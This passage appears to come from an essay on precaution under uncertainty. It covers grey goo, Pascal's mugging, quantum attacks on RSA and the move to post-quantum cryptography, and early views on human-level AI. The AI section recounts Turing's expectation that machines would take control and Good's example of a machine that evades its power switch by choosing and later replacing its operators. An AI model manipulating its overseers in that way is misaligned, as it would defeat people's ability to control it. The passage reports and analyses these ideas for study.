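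Drexler answered in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. He wrote that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain a molecular machine, the ribosome, that builds proteins from coded instructions. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and asked how a machine based on them could make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said he was proposing a different, dry chemistry, in which machinery presses reactive molecules together.

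Neither man had an experiment to settle the matter. Smalley had good objections to one design, as Bohr and Fermi had to a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, but such objections do not rule out every other design. Drexler's ribosome was evidence for molecular machines in general but had little bearing on grey goo. Bacteria are more relevant because they copy themselves outdoors from ordinary materials, which shows that such replication is possible in principle. Yet in more than three billion years they have not reduced the biosphere to dust. Anyone predicting that an artificial replicator would do so has to explain how it would escape the shortages of food and energy that limit bacteria.

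A committee of the US National Research Council studied the question for Congress and concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such machines could carry out, how fast, or with how many errors. It recommended funding experiments.

Chemists have since made some progress. David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a molecule in 2013 that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a set order, and three other chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines. These devices do one or a few jobs in a flask that chemists have prepared. Joy's 20-year period ended in 2020, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler.

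### What people did about grey goo, and what it cost

No government restricted research because of grey goo. In 2000 the Foresight Institute published voluntary guidelines that advised designers to make any replicator depend on fuel or parts not found in nature. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The law also ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, among other subjects.

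The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a report in 2003, when newspapers were running many stories about grey goo. The working group published its report in July 2004. It found no evidence that anybody could make self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and it dealt with the subject in an annex. Most of its safety advice concerned nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen. The group wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and industry to avoid releasing them into the environment until toxicologists knew more. This approach is close to Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic, because the group concentrated its precautions on an existing hazard rather than one that might never exist.

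A month earlier Drexler had retreated from his own scenario in a paper written with Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and published in the journal *Nanotechnology*. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* argued that small machines fixed in place inside a factory would be simpler and more efficient than free-living replicators. It also argued that manufacturing capacity could still grow exponentially, but nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. Drexler compared the new design to a desktop printer. He still held that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, but he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" from what people might deliberately do with powerful manufacturing.

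The precautions therefore took little effort, amounting to some guidelines and parts of a few studies. By Drexler's account, the publicity did more harm. He said that researchers in other fields that had adopted the name nanotechnology wrongly denied the scientific basis of molecular manufacturing to distance themselves from grey goo. He thought the resulting polarisation had hindered both research and discussion of more serious risks. He had an interest in saying so, since the research was his own, but scientists did denounce the idea in public, and Smalley accused him of frightening children. Drexler did not regret warning people, but he wished he had chosen a duller name than grey goo.

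For grey goo, C, the cost of preparing, also includes the harm done by alarming people about something that may never exist. Planners can limit this harm by working quietly, but Drexler and Joy wanted a public debate.

### Pascal's wager and rival catastrophes

The complaint that precaution can justify almost any concern applies naturally to grey goo. The philosopher Neil Manson made the complaint precise in 1999 by comparing arguments from catastrophe with Pascal's wager.

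Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence even if they doubt it. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson set out the bet as a decision under risk, where p is the probability that God exists.

| Choice | God exists | God does not exist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite | Finite | Infinite |
| Do not wager | Finite | Finite | Finite |

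The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so the size of the probability makes no difference when an outcome has infinite value. This is both an attraction and a weakness of Pascal's wager. Hájek and Jackson describe someone who buys one ticket in a million-ticket lottery and resolves to wager for God only if it wins. One millionth of infinity is also infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering at once.

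Manson concentrated on another weakness, the many-gods objection. It is also possible that a different god exists and sends Pascal's believers to hell. Wagering for Pascal's God then carries an infinite expected loss as well as an infinite expected gain, so the calculation can't show whether to wager.

Manson thought a precautionary principle fails in the same way if it demands action against any merely possible catastrophe. Rendall (2017) repeats his example in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. High carbon emissions might cause a catastrophe, but cutting emissions might lead to a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist governments and a nuclear war. The principle then forbids both high emissions and cutting them. A rival catastrophe is just as easy to invent for grey goo. A world that gives up assemblers might lack the one tool that could have stopped an engineered plague.

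Suppose a ban on assemblers lowers the chance of grey goo by a and raises the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by b. If L is the loss from either catastrophe, the ban changes the expected loss by (b − a)L. A larger L raises the stakes, but whether the ban helps or harms depends only on which of a and b is larger. If both are guesses about numbers close to zero, nobody knows whether the ban would help.

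Some defenders of precaution accept the comparison with Pascal. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, bases his case on arguments like those of Pascal and the philosopher William James. Rendall accepts part of the comparison, but he points out that the loss from a ruined planet would be finite, so probabilities matter. People sometimes know which outcome is more likely. Climate scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and nobody has comparable grounds for expecting emissions cuts to lead to nuclear war.

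This reply works well for climate change. It works less well for grey goo, because Joy could explain exponential growth but not how a machine would live on soil and leaves. Rendall also applies his reasoning to the odd possibility that television broadcasts might attract aliens, who might save the Earth or destroy it. He doubts that the two chances cancel exactly, so even a vague hunch about which is larger could be a reason to stop broadcasting. He says the question seems absurd but that people should not dismiss it out of hand.

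Small probabilities remain a difficulty even when the stakes are finite. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal only had to persuade a finite number of people, so a large enough finite reward would persuade even the one who assigns God the smallest positive probability.

A puzzle called Pascal's mugging exploits this. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a well-known version in 2009, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks how unlikely the promise is, and then raises the reward to match. If Pascal says one in a quadrillion, the mugger can offer a thousand quadrillion happy days, for an expected value of a thousand happy days. He can always promise more. A forecaster who can make L as large as he likes is in the same position as the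 mugger, even if he is honest.

Manson's objection weakens the case for restriction more than the case for planning. A ban has large effects, any of which might lead to a rival catastrophe, while it is hard to see how a few safety guidelines could lead to one. Hansson describes a more serious problem for planning, which is that people can produce mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost anything anyone does could start a conflict that grows into a war. One planning programme at a million dollars is cheap, but ten thousand of them cost ten billion, and a planner who pays to prepare for every conceivable catastrophe can no longer claim that preparing costs little. Planners therefore need a way to choose which catastrophes to prepare for.

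### Hansson's two tests

Hansson does not reject all mere possibility arguments. He proposes two tests for finding the weak ones. The argument against a technology has three lines:

1. A can lead to B.
2. People should avoid B.
3. So they should not do A.

Each test looks for another possible outcome, B′, that would defeat the argument.

| | Alternative effects | Alternative causes |
|---|---|---|
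| Plausibility | If people do A, B′ is no less plausible than B | B′ is no less plausible without A than B is with A |
| Urgency | Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B | Avoiding B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B |
| Conclusion | They should do A | They should do A |

"No less plausible" includes cases where nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible. Hansson says that if the two outcomes are equally urgent, the test only cancels the original argument and gives no reason to do A. The same tests can also be used against promised benefits. Hansson applies the test of alternative causes to the claim that nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, arguing that some other technology might provide it instead.

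For grey goo, let A be research on assemblers and B a runaway replicator that destroys the biosphere. To apply the test of alternative effects, a critic needs a good outcome of the same research. Joy's essay mentions several, including cheap solar power and cures for cancer. These are at least as plausible as grey goo, but it is hard to argue that curing cancer is as urgent as preserving all life on Earth. A better candidate is a defence against some other threat to everyone's survival. That might be urgent enough, and nobody can show that it is less plausible than grey goo. The test therefore casts real doubt on the case for banning the research only if the critic can name such a threat that assemblers would help to stop.

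The result of the second test depends on which countries stop the research. If one country stops and others continue, a runaway replicator is about as plausible as before, and the argument for stopping unilaterally fails. Kurzweil's claim of inevitability matters here. A ban that every country obeyed would pass the test, because without assemblers there would be no grey goo.

The test can go wrong when B′ is a different catastrophe from B, which the table also allows. Joy feared that genetic engineers might create a plague. A plague without assemblers is at least as plausible as grey goo with them, and it may be about as urgent to avoid. Taken literally, the test then defeats the argument against assemblers. But the plague could happen whether or not anyone builds assemblers, so it is no reason to build them. A smoker could use the same reasoning to dismiss the risk of lung cancer because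 non-smokers die in car crashes. The test works only if B′ is the same outcome as B, or if avoiding A makes B′ more likely.

Planning does much better on both tests. Here A is carrying on without safety guidelines. The best alternative effect is slightly faster research, which is far less urgent than avoiding B. An alternative cause would be that writing the guidelines leads to grey goo, perhaps by giving somebody the idea, but that is much less plausible than an accident without them. The case for guidelines that impose little burden passes both tests, but neither test helps a planner rank grey goo against other novel catastrophes that also pass.

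In 2011 Hansson included the tests in a five-step procedure, which deals with some of this:

1. *Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.* For assemblers these include cures and clean energy as well as grey goo.
2. *Ask scientists to make the arguments more specific or to refute them.* Phoenix and Drexler did this in 2004 when they argued that a factory would not need free-living replicators. An accident in ordinary manufacturing became much less plausible, but somebody could still build a replicator on purpose.
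3. *Apply the two tests.*
4. *Judge how serious the surviving arguments are,* by asking whether the danger is new, whether it has limits in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system. Grey goo scores as badly as possible on all three.
5. *Look for a course of action that people could defend in retrospect, however things turn out.* The guidelines of 2000 meet this standard. If assemblers had arrived, they would have been useful, and since assemblers have not arrived, they wasted little. A ban would have been hard to defend if the research had turned out to be harmless and useful.

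The second step did the most to weaken the fear of grey goo, and it required engineers to work on the details. The fourth step can mislead a planner who skips the second, because anyone who tries to imagine the worst will produce something new, unlimited and disruptive. Hansson's procedure also takes time and expertise, so nobody could apply all of it to ten thousand scenarios.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

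A simpler rule is to set a probability floor and ignore anything less likely. Pascal can then ignore the mugger, however much he promises. But the rule does not justify ignoring a chain reaction that Fermi gave a 10 percent chance.

People have proposed very different floors below which a probability can be ignored. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because he thought such men ignored that risk. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton put his own floor at about one in two quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower. Buffon's floor looks too high for public safety. The chance that an engine will fail on a given airline flight is at or below it, between about one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, yet few passengers would want pilots to stop training for engine failure.

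Small risks also add up. A government that ignored risks below one in a million could approve a thousand projects that each carried a one in two million chance of catastrophe, and accept a total risk of about one in 2,000 without ever considering it. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* formalizes this kind of difficulty. Unless the principle makes an exception for small increases in catastrophic risk, or for risks that remain small, any increase could outweigh any benefit. But the paper proves that each exception breaks a condition that, its author contends, any good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy.

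A more basic problem with applying the floor to an unbuilt technology is that somebody has to estimate the probability first. In 2000 Joy thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, and a year later Smalley thought they were impossible. A planner would have put grey goo above almost any floor if they believed Joy, and below every floor if they believed Smalley. They would have had to settle the scientific dispute before using the floor, and would then have had little need for it.

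A probability floor is more useful against scenarios that nobody has given any reason to believe, such as Pascal's mugging. In such cases, the evidence behind a probability seems to matter as much as its size. Airlines can act confidently on a very small chance of engine failure because they can calculate it from millions of flights. A figure of one in a million for grey goo would be a guess, and could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

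### "If and then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought the discussion had gone wrong at an earlier point. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes how writers on the ethics of nanotechnology habitually begin by saying that if a certain technology became possible, it would have certain consequences. By the second half of the sentence, they have dropped the "if" and treat the consequences as needing attention now. One of his examples is the argument that if people might achieve molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare for an age of abundance and reorganise its economy.

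Nordmann thinks part of the mistake is confusing physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. Drexler's statement that physical law does not forbid runaway replicators shows only that they are physically possible. Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for present problems, such as electrodes that already alter patients' moods by stimulating their brains.

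He contrasts this with climate change, where the public and politicians became convinced that the trend was real before they looked for remedies. A planner who followed that example would have ignored Szilard's patent in 1934 and taken his warnings seriously only after the discovery of fission.

Some of Nordmann's examples have held up better than others. He mocked a workshop's draft minutes for noting that brain implants had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and that at this rate they might match natural speech by 2020. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, and a team in San Francisco reported 78. These speeds are about half that of conversation, and they came three years after the projected date. Nordmann was right that nobody had learned to read thoughts, since these devices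 decode attempts to speak, but the extrapolation was much more accurate than he supposed.

Nordmann also criticised Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of moving from a lack of certainty to even odds, and of shifting the burden of proof as creationists do. The first charge has some force, because ignorance does not justify a probability of one half. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which does not require even odds. Work on AI has since advanced much further than work on assemblers. Examining current research, as Nordmann advised, might have helped a reader in 2007 distinguish between the two, but dismissing both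 as incredible could not have.

His criticism applies to the planning argument when planners mistake its conclusion, which is a policy, for a forecast. They can guard against this by writing down their estimate of p and revising it. Joy stopped treating assemblers as hypothetical when news about molecular circuits led him to dread them. The Royal Society working group continued to treat them as hypothetical, so it needed only an annex to cover them.

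Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to Nordmann in 2008 in the same journal, *NanoEthics*. She agreed that ethical concern should go where it does the most good, but denied that excluding speculative scenarios achieves this. She argued that people should decide what to think about by asking what they value most, and that a remote scenario may threaten something they value far more than anything at stake in a current dispute. Her reply corrects an omission, since Nordmann selects topics almost entirely by their credibility, which is roughly p, and ignores L.

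Selecting scenarios by value alone, however, would bring back the mugger problem, because the most extravagant scenario would always threaten the most. Neither philosopher gives much weight to lead time, which for grey goo matters as much as credibility or value. Engineers would probably have to build a working assembler before anyone could build a replicator that survives outdoors, and the assembler would be hard to miss unless its makers kept it secret. Ethicists who waited for the assembler would lose little, as long as somebody kept monitoring the chemistry.

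## Quantum computers that could break encryption

Waiting made sense for grey goo because no harm could begin before somebody built an assembler. But the harm from a quantum computer that can break encryption can begin years before the machine exists, because an eavesdropper can record and store encrypted messages now and read them once somebody builds one.

The messages at risk rely on public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. In RSA, the best-known version, each user publishes a large number N, the product of two primes that the user keeps secret. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 binary digits, and the best attack by ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).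 At a billion billion operations a second, the attack would take more than 160 million years.

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method of factoring for a quantum computer. It uses a pattern in remainders. For N = 15, dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2² = 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With a larger N, the two neighbours often share a factor with N, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. If they don't, the attacker tries again with the powers of another number.

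The hard part is finding how often the remainders repeat, which ordinary computers can't do quickly when N is large. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can work on a vast number of powers at once. Measuring the qubits gives only one result, so Shor added a step that makes most of the useless results cancel out, leaving those that reveal how often the remainders repeat. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, note that his discovery threatened all three main public-key schemes of the time, including elliptic-curve encryption, which has shorter keys than RSA.

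### Whether anyone can build one

Slight disturbances cause errors in qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues write that Shor's algorithm needs billions of error-free operations at these key sizes, while a machine without error correction can perform thousands. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and check them constantly for errors.

Some scientists have doubted that quantum computers can work on a large scale. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than there are particles in the observable universe, and that nobody could ever control so many. The usual reply is that engineers operate on only one or two qubits at a time, so they don't have to set each of those numbers. If each operation's error rate is below a certain threshold, they can make a logical qubit as reliable as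 they need by encoding it in more physical qubits.

The mathematician Gil Kalai objects to this reply more directly, arguing that noise in real devices will always be too high for error correction to succeed. In December 2024 Google reported that each time it enlarged a logical qubit, the error rate fell by about half, as theory predicts below the threshold. This is good evidence against Kalai, but it came from a single logical qubit storing information, and an attack on RSA needs more than a thousand logical qubits computing together for hours. Unlike Drexler and Smalley, who had no experiment to settle their dispute, Kalai and his opponents can at least measure what they disagree about.

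### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time should change their encryption first. His reasoning fits into one line. Suppose an organisation starts replacing its encryption now. Let X be the number of years its data must stay secret, Y the number of years the replacement will take, and Z the number of years until the machine exists. The organisation sends its last message under the old encryption in year Y, and that message must stay secret until year X + Y. If the machine arrives before then, an eavesdropper who kept the message can read it while it still matters. Action is therefore already late if

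X + Y > Z.

If X + Y exceeds Z, the difference is also the number of years' worth of messages that become readable too soon. Suppose the replacement takes 10 years and the machine is 15 years away.

| Data | X | X + Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 2 | 12 | Three years to spare |
| Business plans | 10 | 20 | Five years late: messages sent from year 5 to year 10 are exposed |
| Medical records | 30 | 40 | Twenty-five years late: messages from the past 15 years and the next 10 are exposed |

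The medical records are at risk even if the hospital can replace its encryption overnight, because X alone exceeds Z. An eavesdropper can copy the encrypted records now and read them once the machine is built, a threat that security officials call "harvest now, decrypt later". New encryption can protect later messages but not copies already taken. For such data, a warning that comes when the machine is built is always too late, so the chance of late warning, q, is 1.

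Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, only have to be replaced before a quantum computer that can break them arrives. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system for checking identities stays secure as long as nobody can break its encryption at the moment of checking, so X is zero. An exception is a device whose signature-checking code can't be updated after it leaves the factory, because its makers have to consider how long it will stay in use.

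The inequality assumes that the machine will be built. If Kalai is right, Z is infinite and nobody is late. A planner who is unsure can ask how likely the machine is to arrive within X + Y years. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* reports that in April 2015 Mosca gave a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key scheme by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. On those odds, an organisation whose X and Y added up to 16 years in 2015 had an even chance of being late. If 2026 ends without such a break, the same odds imply a 5 in 12 chance of one in the following five years. These are one expert's guesses, but a planner does not need a precise estimate when the chance is that high.

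The inequality also leaves out the size of the loss. There is a loss only if an eavesdropper recorded the message and still wants to read it decades later, and most messages are not worth storing. The case for hurrying is therefore much stronger for government secrets than for online shopping.

### How large the machine must be

Z depends partly on how many qubits an attack needs, and published estimates have fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced this about twentyfold by using approximate arithmetic, storing idle qubits more densely, and using less space to prepare the special states that some operations consume. Both estimates assume the same hardware, a flat grid of qubits with one error per thousand operations.

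He also wrote that he saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions. Other researchers changed the assumptions in 2026. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) is based on single atoms that the machine can move around. Pappalardo and colleagues use cat qubits, which are superconducting circuits in which bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, are very rare.

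| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The title of the atomic-qubit paper refers to elliptic-curve encryption with 256-bit keys. Estimates for breaking it range from about 10,000 to 26,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates half a million qubits for a flat superconducting grid.

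The fall from 20 million to one million qubits is the more worrying evidence, because both estimates are for the same hypothetical machine. The cat-qubit figure requires each qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips. Even an easier test problem would require two months between flips, far longer than anything measured so far. With a bit flip every hour or so, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. Pappalardo and most of his colleagues work for Alice & Bob, a French company that makes cat qubits, so they have an interest in a low estimate. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* confirms that existing machines are far too small.

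### From a warning to a deadline

In August 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it planned to move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. It advised anyone who had not yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend heavily on doing so. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, invited cryptographers to propose replacements and attack each other's proposals. In August 2024 NIST published three standards, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. Two of them depend on problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows a fast way to solve these problems on a quantum or a conventional computer.

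Choosing a standard is only the start of Y. Moody and colleagues wrote in NIST's November 2024 draft plan that organisations have historically taken 10 to 20 years to get from a new standard to full use, which would mean 2034 to 2044 if counted from 2024. NIST proposed to deprecate the most common older schemes after 2030 and to disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key schemes after 2035. Owners could still use deprecated schemes at their own risk. Gidney supported both dates. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he preferred security "to not be contingent on progress being slow".

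In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems to the new encryption between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems. Suppose, for illustration, that this would prevent a $100 billion loss. The now-or-never rule then favours paying if p, the chance that the machine arrives in the period that matters, is above about 7 percent. Someone 90 percent sure that Kalai is right could still support the spending, provided they expect the machine to arrive fairly soon if he is wrong.

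The government has since moved its main deadlines earlier. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June, requires civilian agencies to protect key agreement in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), that keep 2035 as the date for the remaining systems. OMB acknowledges that a machine able to break current encryption "is not yet known to exist", but thinks one may appear in the coming decade.

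In October, NIST published guidance for meeting the new deadlines. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their own migrations in 2029. National security systems follow a separate schedule. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and all the systems must use them by 2035.

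In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, said 2031 was "way too late" because adversaries are already collecting data. Mosca's inequality supports her view for long-lived secrets. If an agency sends a message under the old encryption in December 2030 and must protect it for 25 years, the message is safe only if no eavesdropper gets a quantum computer that can break that encryption before the end of 2055. But agencies might not be able to meet an earlier deadline, and it would make the work more expensive. OMB wants them to save money by upgrading encryption when they replace equipment anyway, which is harder to do in four years than in ten.

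### The risk in the replacement

New encryption can have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Early in 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break Rainbow, a signature scheme that was a finalist in NIST's competition, in a weekend. That July NIST kept another scheme, SIKE, for further study, and by the end of the month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had published an attack on it. The attack ran on an ordinary computer and, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, took 62 minutes. An organisation that had hurried to replace its old encryption with SIKE would have lost protection against existing computers in order to guard against a quantum computer that might never be built.

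One precaution is to use old and new encryption together. Two computers agree on one secret by each method, then combine both secrets into the final key. If they do this correctly, an attacker has to break both methods. Suppose the old method has a 30 percent chance of being broken while the data still matters, and the new one has a 5 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1.5 percent. Until a quantum computer can break the old method, the combination should be at least as strong as the old method alone, even if the new one provides no security.

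Moody and colleagues warn that the added complexity of these hybrids can create security holes, and that organisations will probably have to migrate again later to drop the old half. The new schemes also take up more space. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, lists a signature of 2,420 bytes for one of the new standards, against 384 for a common form of RSA. He expects this to cause problems where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation and communication between vehicles.

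### Why few people objected

Critics say precautionary reasoning can justify almost any fear, but few have made that objection about quantum computers. The threat is unusually specific. Shor published the steps of the attack, so cryptographers can list the schemes it would break and leave the rest alone. Moody and colleagues expect no need to replace the standards for symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key. NIST's competition also let governments delay most of the spending until cryptographers had tested the replacement schemes. A full migration in 2015 would have been premature because there was no agreed replacement.

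The precaution also leaves physicists free to build the machine. Inside Privacy's *Trump Administration Releases Two Executive Orders on Quantum* reports that Trump signed the order on encryption and another to promote American quantum technology on the same day. If the second order succeeds, it will shorten Z and leave less time to carry out the first.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in New Zealand, thinks the quantum threat distracts from the ordinary security failures that attackers exploit every day, much as Nordmann thought speculation about nanotechnology distracted ethicists. But the migration has some value against ordinary attackers too. OMB wants agencies to make their encryption easy to swap, which would help them respond if somebody breaks a scheme without a quantum computer, as Castryck and Decru did with SIKE.

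## Human-level AI while most experts thought it remote, 1951 to 2017

Cryptographers could prepare for quantum computers because Shor had published the attack step by step. People who worried about human-level AI had no such description, only the example of the human brain and some guesses about how fast machines were improving. They reached very different conclusions about what to do.

In an 1863 article quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and urged people to destroy every one of them. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed all machines invented in the previous 271 years. A professor there had argued that it was safer to stop machines early. Existing machines' lack of consciousness did not reassure him, because molluscs have little consciousness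 either and machines were improving much faster than animals had. Butler was writing satire, and his characters spend years arguing over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle. They also fight a civil war over the policy, which reportedly kills half the population. The professor's argument had not accounted for that risk.

### Turing and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing took the possibility just as seriously but recommended nothing. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine whose answers to typed questions people would find extremely difficult to tell from a person's. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to write the program. He also considered the danger that machines might come to think better than people, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".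 If it happened at all, he expected it within the next thousand years.

Turing compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humans. He said that hardly anyone disputes that they could, but nobody worries about it because it would take millions of years. He mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments only to say that people would feel humbled even if that worked.

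In another radio talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that once machines began to think they would probably soon overtake people, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. If he was right, the first thinking machines would give little warning of the more dangerous ones. The chance of late warning, q, would then be high, which is a reason to prepare early even for a remote technology, though Turing did not draw that conclusion.

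I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, at first wanted AI development to go faster. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he believed human survival depended on building one early. His one proviso was that the machine should be docile enough to tell people how to control it, which meant relying on the machine to plan for its own control.

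Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He proposed only an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

Good also explained why a power switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend older men as its operators, because they wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. It could later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's motivation, as they should to politicians'.

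The association did not appear by 1980. MIRI, probably its closest equivalent, began in 2000 under another name, and its founders initially wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. Good had become more pessimistic by then. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected in 1998 that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival" in his claim about building the machine early.

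### The AAAI panel, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, all established researchers. After months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes.

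In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report as the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the comparison with the biologists of 1975 was limited. The biologists had recently halted some experiments and urgently needed to respond to a new ability, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

The panel was sceptical overall that an intelligence explosion would occur or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Its members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish the forms it could take and work out how likely each was.

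This advice is easy to defend even if p is very low. Software engineers need better verification anyway, so only a small part of its cost counts as preparation for superintelligence. Work on the definition could show whether the danger was real, which is what Randall wants from a precaution.

The panel's advice about public communication is harder to defend. The subgroup that discussed loss of control suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. But Horvitz and Selman gave neither a probability nor the reasons. If researchers still had to work out how likely an intelligence explosion was, it was too early to reassure the public. Slow progress in the past was also weak evidence that there would be a long warning, as the discovery of fission had shown.

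A second subgroup was more cautious about a nearer danger. Its members imagined malicious software that could learn about people over long periods and then act against them in secret. They knew of no attempt to build any, but they recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before there was evidence of such crimes. As with superintelligence, this was precaution under uncertainty, but criminals already wrote viruses and could plausibly add machine learning to them, whereas nobody could describe the steps to an intelligence explosion.

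A third subgroup considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes costly, unforeseen harm, and how people would respond to machines that appear to care about them.

The panel's lasting effect was mostly on institutions. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a new long-running study of AI's effects back to the panel. Selman recalled in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the general feeling in 2009 had favoured careful study without urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

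### Aliens and Mars

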